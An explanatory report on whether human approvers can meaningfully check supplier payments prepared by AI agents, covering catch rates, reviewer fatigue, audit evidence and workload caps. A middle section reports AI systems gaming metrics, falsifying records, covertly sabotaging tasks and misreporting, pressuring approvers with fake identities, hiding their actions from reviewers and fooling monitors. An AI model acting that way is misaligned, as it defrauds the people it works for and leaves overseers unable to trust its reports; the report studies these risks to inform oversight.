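Evidence from people who handle company finances is thinner. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI accounting software. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. The researchers, quoted in CFO Dive, say more cautiously that less experienced staff might trust the software despite its low confidence, or might make too little use of its suggestions.

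Unlike the other studies, this one has evidence from real firms, but the software mainly did bookkeeping, such as sorting transactions into categories. An accountant can correct a misfiled expense at the end of the month, but money sent to a criminal may be gone by then. The senior accountants' advantage also depended on the software reporting low confidence, which an agent may not do for a forged invoice it has read correctly.

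Field data also can't separate the effect of the software from differences between the firms that buy it and those that don't. To avoid this problem, Choi and Xie planned an experiment in which about 300 accountants would categorize transactions and reconcile accounts, some with AI and some without. They wanted to study errors, among other things. Their registry entry, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), listed no results when they last updated it in April 2025. Neither task involves releasing a payment.

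A 2026 experiment by researchers at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG comes closer. Under the registered design (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*), managers in finance or human resources would review drafts with planted errors. The finance managers would get expense and budget documents. Everyone in a field would see the same drafts, but the researchers would attribute them to an AI tool, a human employee, or an "AI employee" named ALEX-3. According to Success, a business magazine, 1,261 managers took part and had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could.

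*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reported that managers found 18% fewer errors when the label was "AI employee". They were also 9 percentage points less likely to hold individuals accountable for errors and 8 points more likely to hold the AI accountable. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* gives a narrower result, that managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts found 16% fewer errors than with the "AI tool" label. The effect may therefore be weaker or absent at other companies.

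Both figures are relative declines, so they don't show what share of errors the reviewers caught. They are still the most relevant results for payments in one respect, because the reviewers were managers judging the kind of document they handle at work, and only their belief about its author changed. Some firms give their payment agent a name and a job title, and managers might check its invoices less closely as a result.

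No published experiment appears to have measured how many false account numbers finance staff catch when a few are hidden in a long queue of payments prepared by an agent. These agent studies also don't test dual authorization, since every catch rate in them describes one person deciding alone. Any prediction of how a second approver would behave after seeing the first one's sign-off on an agent's work is therefore a guess based on research on nurses, mammograms and circuit boards.

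## What can the approver see if the agent itself is at fault?

Even an approver who reads every request closely can reject a bad payment only if something they can see looks wrong. The $48,200 payment for cartons could be bad because the agent made a mistake, because someone deceived it, or because it pursued a goal its owner did not set. Which clues the manager sees, and how many, depends on the cause.

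### One payment, three faults

An agent may pick the wrong company when the vendor master lists two with nearly the same name. Language models are prone to such mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists fabricated answers, misstated confidence and sensitivity to small changes in wording among their weaknesses. After an honest mistake, the invoice still carries the right name, so a manager who opens the scan can compare it with the payee on the screen. Processing the invoice twice might also expose the error, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, as Davidovic and Tourpe explain. But this won't warn the manager if both runs pick the same wrong company.

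A criminal can deceive the agent by emailing new bank details in the supplier's name, as happened to the human staff at Mississippi Silicon, or by planting text in a document that the agent treats as an instruction to change the account. In both cases, the approver's screen shows the right supplier, the right amount and a matched order. The clues are in the original message and in the history of the supplier's record, which shows a recent change of account. The agent's log may also help, because a deceived agent isn't concealing anything and the log should show that the account number came from an email.

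For the last case, suppose the firm judges its agent by how many invoices it clears before the end of the month. The warehouse has again counted 4,600 cartons against the 5,000 billed, but the agent records 5,000, so the match succeeds and the firm pays about $3,900 for cartons it never received. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the job. In a more extreme version, the agent would send the money to an account of its own choosing. In both versions, the payment goes through because the record is false, so the manager can't expect to detect the problem by reading the record.

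| Where the manager looks | Wrong company chosen | Forged bank details | Falsified count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval screen | Payee's name slightly off | Nothing odd, unless it marks a changed account | Nothing odd |
| Original email and invoice | A different company name | Perhaps an odd sender address | Nothing odd, because the invoice is genuine |
| Agent's own log | Which company it chose | Where the account number came from | Possibly the same false count |
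| Agent's answer to a question | A correction, or a defense of the choice | The criminal's account number again | Possibly the same false count |
| Evidence the agent can't alter | The contract names the right company | The supplier denies the change by phone | The warehouse's own sheet shows 4,600 |

Only the evidence in the bottom row exposes all three faults, and it takes the most work to get. The manager also doesn't know in advance which fault to look for.

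### The agent makes the case for its own payment

An agent may fetch the invoice and the warehouse count, summarize them, file them and write the note that recommends payment. If two managers rely on that note, its errors mislead both of them. If the agent can also edit the underlying files, a manager who opens them may still find only what the agent put there.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent altered a financial record that someone might later check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had access to the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. A spreadsheet of the company's assets listed a $35,000 transfer to him personally. The founder called the line outdated and asked the agent to clean up the file. The agent replaced the line with a general reserve for closing costs, and the file then added up to $180,000,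 the figure the investors had already received. Anyone who later checked that figure against the spreadsheet would have found that the two matched.

In that run, the person giving the orders was the wrongdoer, and the agent went along with him. But it refused his next request, which was to rewrite board minutes to imply approval of the payment. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the investors the misleading figure. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behavior, so the case shows that an agent can hide evidence, but not how often agents would.

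In another simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly disabled it against its instructions, and then reported a successful run with no errors. When the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary left out any changes, the agent admitted what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did so in 200 runs, and the eleventh did so once.

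For a payment approver, this suggests asking about specific facts, such as who counted the cartons and where the account number came from, because "Is this payment correct?" invites another summary. But even a specific question depends on the agent answering truthfully. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, checked five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

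### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

An agent's convincing explanation is good evidence for a payment only if bad payments rarely have convincing explanations too. Vendors often present these explanations as a safeguard because they give the approver something to judge.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 payments a year, the agent's note looks convincing for 99% of the 9,980 sound payments and 90% of the 20 bad ones. A manager who queries every unconvincing note stops 2 bad payments, lets 18 through, and questions about 100 sound ones. Among the payments with convincing notes, 0.18% are bad, compared with 0.20% of all payments, so a convincing note is almost no evidence that a payment is sound. An agent that is mistaken or deceived will tend to produce convincing notes too, since it writes just as fluently when its facts are wrong.

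This problem had already come up in experiments with earlier AI systems. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

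The result has largely held for language models, which write longer and more natural explanations than those systems did. Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

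That is some support for linking to the invoice and the order on the approval screen. But a source helps only if it conflicts with the agent's wrong answer, and a forged invoice won't. The approver also can't count on spotting a contradiction in the agent's output, because the agent may not leave one in.

Long explanations can mislead people too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was. This could help with an invoice the agent had trouble reading, but it wouldn't help with a clear, well-made forgery.

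Training can make the problem worse. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for seeming right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After this training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24% on questions about a text and 18% on programming problems.

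Nobody set out to build a deceptive model in that experiment. Training a payment agent on which of its requests managers approve would create similar pressure, and the agent might get better at writing requests that win approval without getting better at paying the right supplier. None of these experiments involved payments, and their participants usually could not phone anyone to check.

### An agent that pressed a human approver

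An agent can also invent people to pressure the human who has to approve its work. One did so in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks, over 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The public can't buy the models in that configuration. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that no permitted solution existed.

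In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs that involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and pressed them for approval using several fake identities it had created. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that the incident caused no real-world harm.

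Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the agent trying to finish its task. The incident is good evidence that an agent can put social pressure on an approver even when no criminal is directing it. It is weak evidence of how often a payment agent would do so, because this agent's task was hacking and AISI had removed safeguards that a commercial product would normally have.

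The maintainer could also inspect the code itself, an advantage that a payment approver often lacks. No number of fake supporters could change what the code did. In the carton example, the approver might face similar pressure from messages that appear to come from the supplier and a colleague in purchasing, asking why the payment is late. The approver could not tell from the account number on the screen whether the payment was legitimate.

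AISI's researchers later replayed the incident in simulation to find out why the agent acted as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The invalid reasons the researchers identified all favored continuing the attack.

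The researchers also added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay. A manager could therefore ask an agent whether a payment would be wrong, get the right answer, and learn little about what the agent will do. After the researchers added a section telling the agent not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

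False reasoning can also mislead software that checks the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it look justified. A firm that uses a second AI system to review its payment agent faces the same risk if the reviewer relies on the agent's account of the facts.

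The researchers then built 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models also recognized more often that they were being tested for this, so the researchers could not tell how much the models' behavior had really improved. The researchers limit their findings to cybersecurity challenges.

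### Cheating rates and diverted money

The security company Gray Swan publishes the widest current comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

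These rates can't be used to estimate how many of a firm's payments an agent would corrupt. The test counts much more than taking money. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That was careless and harmful, but the agent was doing the job it had been given. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, which most routine invoices may not.

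The rates also depend heavily on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

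If a firm's agents share a record of past work, a manager who refuses a payment with a falsified count stops that payment, but other agents can still copy the method from the record. The habit can also carry over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no one else's work. The rates don't measure theft, but they have some bearing on it. The headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the same case for taking small cheats seriously.

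There appears to be no publicly documented case of an agent diverting a company's money for its own purposes. The closest is probably in *Let It Flow*, a technical report on an agent called ROME. ROME's developers at Alibaba found that it had used their training servers to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. This took up the company's processor time, but the agent did not redirect a payment.

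A public collection of complaints about agents weakly supports the same conclusion. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 unverified user reports. Its published categories include destructive actions (622 reports) and misuse of credentials (49), but none for diverted money, though a broader category could include such cases. The reports come largely from sites where programmers discuss software, and a finance department that lost money this way would be unlikely to post about it there.

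The absence of cases is only partly reassuring. Few firms have let agents pay suppliers for long, and a case would be counted only if someone traced a missing payment to the agent's conduct. An investigator who found a false account number in the vendor master would probably suspect a forged email or a dishonest employee first. For now, honest mistakes and forged invoices are much better supported reasons to check an agent's payments than misconduct by the agent.

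### Where an agent is easier to check than a clerk

An approver may be more willing to send back a doubtful payment, even repeatedly, when the request comes from an agent rather than a colleague. A colleague may be the approver's boss, as in the SEC case where subordinates approved wires on instruction. An agent has no rank and can't damage the approver's career, and refusing its request doesn't hurt anyone's feelings.

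An agent can still pass on pressure from senior people, for example by noting that the chief financial officer wants the payment out today. It can also retaliate against a rejection, even without feeling hurt. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. A firm can prevent much of this by blocking its payment agent from messaging approvers outside the payment system.

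The agent may also make fewer errors than a clerk. It can compare every line of an invoice with the order, and it doesn't get tired. Davidovic and Tourpe note that newer models produce fewer plausible but false statements, though the problem remains. No published study seems to compare the payment errors of agents and clerks directly.

An agent's clearest advantage over a clerk is probably that a firm can have software log every file the agent opens and every change it makes. A clerk can't produce a complete record of what they read and why they chose an account number. The AISI researchers also had the model's written reasoning, which they considered crucial to understanding the July incident.

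That written reasoning is less reliable than a record of actions. The Record reports that Anthropic's research found such reasoning often inaccurate, although METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has argued that it can still be highly informative. For the falsified carton count, an entry made by the warehouse system showing that the agent changed 4,600 to 5,000 at 2:14 p.m. would be better evidence than any explanation from the agent. The manager would need to see that entry before releasing the payment, but most approval screens show only the result of the match.

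## How many payments can one person check?

A log that records every change an agent makes helps only if the approver has time to read it. A manager who spends six hours a day approving payments would have 108 seconds for each if there were 200 a day, and less than 11 seconds if there were 2,000.

Coupa's batch-creation agent handled 2,395 payments in five weeks, or about 96 per working day. One person approving them full-time, for six hours a day, would have almost four minutes for each. Few managers have that much time, and one who spends half an hour a day on approvals would have 19 seconds per payment.

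### What a real check involves

To check the $48,200 carton payment against evidence, and not just read the screen, a manager would have to look at four things:

- **Payee.** Does the name on the payment match the company that signed the contract?
- **Bank details.** Is the account number the one the supplier gave before this invoice arrived? If it has changed, the manager has to call the supplier on a number the firm already had.
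- **Contract.** Did the firm agree to this price and quantity, and has it already paid this bill?
- **Delivery.** How many cartons did the warehouse's own sheet record?

The Department of Defense (2025) sets a similar standard for US officials who approve charges on government purchase cards, the credit cards that employees use to buy supplies. They must review every transaction and its supporting documents, and confirm that the purchase was proper, that the employee had authority to make it, and that the goods arrived.

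The time this check takes will vary a lot between firms, but an average of five minutes seems a reasonable assumption if the documents are easy to open and few payments need a phone call. At that pace, one manager can check 72 payments in six hours. Radiologists (30 to 90 seconds per scan) and Yan's participants (about 8 to 12 seconds per request) worked much faster, but everything they had to judge was on the screen.

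A manager who checks 2,000 payments a day has 11 seconds for each. That is enough time to read the payee and amount and perhaps notice that something is odd, but not to open the contract or the warehouse sheet, or to call anyone. Even a conscientious manager therefore can't use the evidence that would expose a false account number.

### A year of 500,000 payments

Suppose a firm's agents prepare 500,000 payments a year, or 2,000 on each of 250 working days, and one in 10,000 is bad, which makes 50 bad payments a year. That rate is a twentieth of the 0.2% in the earlier example, as it might be if automated checks had already removed the more obvious frauds. Suppose also that each bad payment is for $48,200, like the carton invoice, and that the firm never recovers the money.

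| Catch rate | Bad payments stopped, of 50 | Bad payments released | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7 | 43 | $2.1 million |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | $1.2 million |
| 89% | 44 or 45 | 5 or 6 | $0.3 million |

The 14% and 89% are roughly what the human testers and the software classifier achieved in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, and the 50% is a value in between. Nobody measured any of these rates on payments.

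The approver will also question some sound payments. If they question 3% of them, about as often as Claude Code's users refuse a request, they will make about 15,000 needless queries a year, or 60 every working day. That is more than 2,100 needless queries for each bad payment stopped if the approver catches 14% of bad payments, and still nearly 340 if they catch 89%.

Someone has to answer those queries, and at the 14% catch rate, a colleague who handled all of them would see a bad payment about once every seven weeks. With bad payments that rare, the colleague would also be subject to the prevalence effect and might start approving queried payments without checking them properly.

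At $100 each, the figure used earlier for staff time and delay, the queries also cost the firm $1.5 million a year. An approver who stops 7 bad payments saves about $340,000, and one who stops 25 saves $1.2 million. To cover the cost of the queries, the approver has to stop about 31 of the 50 bad payments, or 62%. If each bad payment instead cost $123,000, the average loss in the FBI's business email compromise complaints, stopping about 12 would be enough.

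Telling approvers to be more suspicious may not make the savings cover the cost, because they would also raise more queries. Better evidence could raise the catch rate without adding queries, but it takes more time per payment.

### When reviewing everything lets more through

These calculations assume that the approver is equally careful all day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the requests pile up. The simulation concerns coding agents. Software gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100, allows the low-scoring actions, and sends the rest to a person. The chance that the person stops a dangerous action is

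r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they tire. Up to that point, the reviewer stops every dangerous action. Each further review then lowers the chance by two percentage points until it reaches 20%, where it stays. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is down to 60% after 45 reviews and to 20% after 65.

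A dangerous action can get through because the software allowed it without review or because a tired reviewer approved it. Sending more actions for review makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Turan varied the share of 125 test actions sent to the reviewer to find the share that let the least danger through.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
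|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, more dangerous actions get through when the reviewer sees everything. The percentages are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions and labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. A payment queue has very few bad items, so the best shares in the table don't apply to it.

The formula can still illustrate what happens in a payment queue. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who starts fresh each morning and faces 2,000 payments a day would be down to 20% reliability after 90 payments, with 1,910 still to check. Over the whole day, the reviewer would stop about 23% of the bad payments. At that rate, the reviewer would stop 11 or 12 of the 50 bad payments in a year.

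If software picked out 50 payments a day, the same reviewer would stop every bad one among them. This is better than reviewing everything if the selection contains more than 23% of all the bad payments. Fifty payments chosen at random would contain only 2.5% of them, so whether selection helps depends on how well the software ranks payments by risk. A payment to a false account number that the agent copied from a convincing email may not rank high.

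A criminal could also take advantage of a tired reviewer. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the attack had any chance. A payment fraudster might not need to send anything extra, and could instead time a forged invoice for the end of the quarter, when the approver's queue is longest.

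Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Turan acknowledges that the harm from reviewing everything follows directly from that assumption, and a study of real reviewers would have to confirm it. The nearest real measurement is the decline among Anthropic's testers, but their catch rate started at only about 17%, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. If payment approvers resemble those testers, they would stop at most 8 or 9 of the 50 bad payments, even if the software gave them a shorter queue containing all 50.

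Turan also limits the argument to judgments that have no objectively right answer, and gives banking fraud as an example of a case it doesn't cover. When the truth comes out, a firm can check the person's and the software's decisions against it and rely on whichever does better. Most payment approvals also have a right answer, because whether an account belongs to the supplier is a matter of fact. Approvers may well still tire, but a firm doesn't have to rely on an assumed curve to decide how much they should review.

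### Signing in bulk

In March 2023, the newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Its reporters, working with The Capitol Forum, relied on internal documents and former employees. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When they didn't match, a doctor signed the denial, usually as part of a batch. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

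One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. That is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds per claim, but it would have been more than 10,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

The system was meant to solve a cost problem that firms also have with small supplier payments. Before the system, according to former executives, processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often paid the claim instead. The software made denials cheap, but many states still required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer could deny it on medical grounds. Cigna kept the doctor's signature but, according to the former employees, dropped nearly all of the review. It also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

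Cigna disputes this account. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described the process as simple code-matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applied after the patient was treated. It said the software automatically paid most of the claims it checked, and the denials made up less than 1% of all claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

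That filing comes from a lawsuit that patients brought in a California federal court. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits but let them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in members' interests. Three of the six original plaintiffs remained by then, and another left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12, leaving two.

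The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, shows that the lawyers were still questioning witnesses. They proposed October 29 as the date for the patients to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027, so a ruling on how carefully the doctors reviewed these claims may be some time away.

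Like payment approvers, Cigna's doctors received a list of cases that software had already sorted, along with the expected answer. The doctors, however, were signing refusals of claims that no AI agent had prepared, while a payment approver usually signs a release. Both may also be slow to learn of their mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. A supplier whose money has gone to a criminal is much more likely to complain, but perhaps not for months.

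US mortgage companies had a similar scandal around 2010, which the press called "robo-signing". Employees signed thousands of foreclosure affidavits a month, swearing to courts that they had personal knowledge of loan files they had not read. The oath gave them a strong legal reason to read what they signed, but the volume left them no time.

### Official limits on an approver's workload

The US Defense Department has tried to prevent this by limiting how many cardholders one official can oversee. The need for a limit was clear at a Navy research center in San Diego, where a single official approved the purchase-card bills of 1,526 employees. That figure comes from *Purchase Cards* (2001), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

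The department's goal was five to seven cardholders per approver. The center would have needed 218 to 305 approvers to meet it. GAO did not consider adding several hundred approvers practical or economical, and recommended issuing fewer cards instead.

The Navy cut its cardholders from about 59,000 in June 2001 to about 25,000 by March 2002 and set a maximum of seven cardholders per approver. But *Purchase Cards* (Kutz and Ryan, 2002), GAO's later testimony to Congress, reported that some approvers still certified monthly bills for more than 100 cardholders. Those bills contained thousands of transactions and regularly exceeded $1 million.

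Much of the review seems to have been superficial. Four Navy and Marine Corps commands went back over about 1,225,000 transactions and reported problems with 0.1% of them. GAO examined a sample of 624 and found that about 15% were potentially fraudulent, improper or questionable. GAO used a broader definition, so the gap overstates what the commands missed. However, the commands' coordinators told GAO that they hadn't had enough time for the review.

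GAO also looked for signs that someone had compared each bill with its receipts before certifying it. Between 80% and 98% of transactions had none, depending on the location. Some approvers may have checked a bill without leaving a mark on it. But the Navy couldn't pay a bill without certification, so officials were likely to sign whether or not they had checked, and the auditors had good reason not to count a signature as evidence of a check.

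When someone did read the statements, they could catch improper purchases. One Atlantic Fleet cardholder made more than $250,000 in unauthorized purchases over about ten months, including remote-control helicopters and a dog. Then a supply official began reviewing the monthly statements and noticed more than $80,000 in unsupported charges. The cardholder confessed when officials asked about them.

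Other agencies had the same problem as the Navy. Nextgov's *Charging problems* (2004) reports that GAO found, among other problems with how agencies managed their cards, that approvers had too many statements to review and so checked them only cursorily. In 2012 Congress drew on GAO's recommendations in requiring executive agencies to adopt controls on purchase cards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*.

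The cap of seven is still in force. Under the U.S. Army's *Span of Control* (2026), which took effect in March, an approver with eight or more card accounts needs a waiver. The request goes to a more senior official at 11 accounts and to a still more senior one at 20. There must be a reasonable expectation that the approver can review every transaction thoroughly and certify the bill within five business days. Officials must also consider the number of transactions as well as accounts, but the rule sets no maximum for transactions.

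### Could such a cap survive agents?

Limiting the number of accounts per approver works reasonably well when people make the purchases, because one person can make only so many. In fiscal year 2001, the Defense Department's 230,000 cardholders made about 10.7 million transactions, or about four a month each. An approver with seven average cardholders therefore had about 27 transactions a month to review. An agent could make 2,000 payments a day from one account, so an approver with seven such agents would have 14,000 payments a day to review and still be within a cap of seven accounts.

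A cap for agents would have to count payments. To keep each approver at 27 payments a month, the firm with 500,000 payments a year would need more than 1,500 approvers. At five minutes per payment, each approver would spend a little over two hours a month checking them. A firm with full-time approvers would need far fewer, because each could check more payments.

| Time per payment | Payments per approver per day | Approvers needed | Approvers needed for two approvals per payment |
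|---|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 2,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 108 seconds | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 28 | 56 |

The 15,000 queries would need nearly two more people if each took ten minutes to resolve.

Most firms would find 28 approvers hard to justify. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2.8 million a year, while the 50 bad payments would cost $2.4 million if all of them got through. If each bad payment cost $123,000 instead, the approvers would cover their cost by stopping 23 of the 50. These sums leave out deterrence, and the number of bad payments might rise if criminals or employees learned that nobody was checking.

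A firm under this kind of pressure can nominally keep to a cap by counting each batch as one approval. Checking an average Coupa batch of 171 payments at five minutes each would take one approver more than two days, but approving it takes only one click. Software could prevent this by counting every payment in a batch and refusing further approvals once the approver reaches the daily limit. The remaining payments would have to wait, and once suppliers began to complain, managers would want the limit raised.

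A firm could send its approvers fewer payments, just as the Navy issued fewer cards. For example, approvers could check only a sample and spend the full five minutes on each payment. Payments outside the sample would then be checked only by software, or not at all.

Limiting approvers' workloads doesn't ensure that they check anything. At the four commands GAO audited in 2002, the average approver was within the limit of seven cardholders, yet most of the transactions GAO tested showed no sign of a proper review. Approvers generally had other duties that took priority, and their annual ratings mostly didn't cover their work as approvers. One coordinator told GAO that some approvers feared questioning certain purchases could harm their careers. A firm that limits its approvers to 72 payments a day would also have to keep the six hours needed for checking free of other work and make it safe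 for approvers to refuse payments.

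## How can a firm tell whether its approvers are checking?

A company's record of approvals has the same weakness as the Navy's certified card bills, because the entry looks the same whether the approver read the request carefully or just clicked. A complete record therefore shows that staff followed the procedure, but it gives very little evidence of how well they checked.

### What auditors count as evidence

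The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, ranks four ways to test a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Applied to a manager who approves payments, they are:

1. asking the manager how they review payments
2. watching the manager do it
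3. inspecting the documents that the review left behind
4. doing the check again and comparing the result

Asking approvers whether they check payments is never enough by itself. A stored approval is documentary evidence, but its value depends on what it records. If the manager has noted "called the supplier on the number in the 2023 contract, account unchanged", an auditor can look up the contract and the phone record, whereas an approval with no note gives the auditor nothing to follow up.

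Another test in the standard is whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do it. The subordinates who approved wires on their boss's instructions did not. The standard also lists a change in the volume or nature of transactions as something that can make a control riskier. A firm that replaces its clerks with agents has changed both, so it should test its approvals again even if the managers and the rules stay the same.

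Repeating the check is the strongest of the four tests, but it works poorly when bad payments are rare. At the 0.2% base rate used earlier, an internal auditor who thoroughly checks 25 released payments chosen at random has at most a 5% chance of finding even one bad payment. If all 25 are sound, the auditor can't tell from the results whether the manager studied every invoice or opened none.

A clean report from the outside auditor is also weak evidence. Outside auditors look for problems large enough to matter to the financial statements, and $48,200 is seldom enough to matter at a large company. They also sometimes test too little. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) found that in 2 of the 64 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025, the firm had not sufficiently tested the controls it selected. In 2023 it was 6 of 57. The inspectors mostly choose riskier audits,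 so these figures don't give the rate for all of the firm's work.

### What the payment software can measure

Most payment software records more than the approval itself, and a firm can get several measures from those records. Each is more useful for spotting an approver who isn't checking than for confirming that one is.

**Time per approval** is the easiest measure to collect. A manager who approves a payment in two seconds has not opened the contract. But a long time doesn't show close attention, since the manager's mind may have wandered. The measure can also make a careful manager look careless if they phone the supplier before opening the approval screen. When a manager approves 171 payments as a batch, the software may record only one time for all of them.

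**The refusal rate** doesn't show which payments were bad, so it has the same flaw as the approval rate of Claude Code's users. It is also unreliable for one person over a short period. If 0.2% of payments are bad, a manager who handles 1,000 will see two bad ones on average, but has about a 13% chance of seeing none. Setting a target for refusals would only encourage managers to hold up sound payments.

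**Documents opened** is a more informative measure, if the firm counts the right documents. A manager who never opened the supplier's earlier correspondence can't have found the old account number there. Opening the invoice proves much less, since the invoice may be forged. Managers who learn that the software counts clicks can also open a file and close it without reading it.

A firm needs to read the **questions approvers ask** as well as count them. At Citibank, the checker and the manager exchanged emails about the Revlon payment, and both were wrong about where the money would go. "Which number did you call?" is a better sign of checking than "All good?" An approver may also ask fewer questions because the agent has already attached the answers, or because the approver knows the suppliers well.

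**Errors found later** come closest to measuring what the firm wants to know, but they leave out the errors it hasn't found, so the more errors a firm misses, the better its approvers look. The manager who stops 12 of 20 bad payments lets 8 through. If the firm has found only 4 of those 8 by the end of the year, the manager appears to have stopped 12 of 16, or 75%, when the true figure is 60%.

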